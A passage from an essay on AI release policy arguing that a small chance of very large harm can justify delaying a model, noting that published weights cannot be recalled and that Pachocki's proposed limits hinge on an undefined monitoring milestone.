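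The drawbacks of delay don't justify ignoring an unlikely but very large harm. If the unsafe model in the example would do harm of 1,000 instead of 50, even a 1% chance of that harm would outweigh the expected benefit, and a long delay would be worthwhile. A developer can usually end a delay, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. The objection to delay is strongest when tests are unlikely to reveal anything new, or when nobody has said what result would be good enough. Pachocki's limits would last until monitoring reached "a certain concrete milestone". Until developers agree on what that is, cautious reviewers could always ask for more evidence and enthusiasts could always say they had enough.
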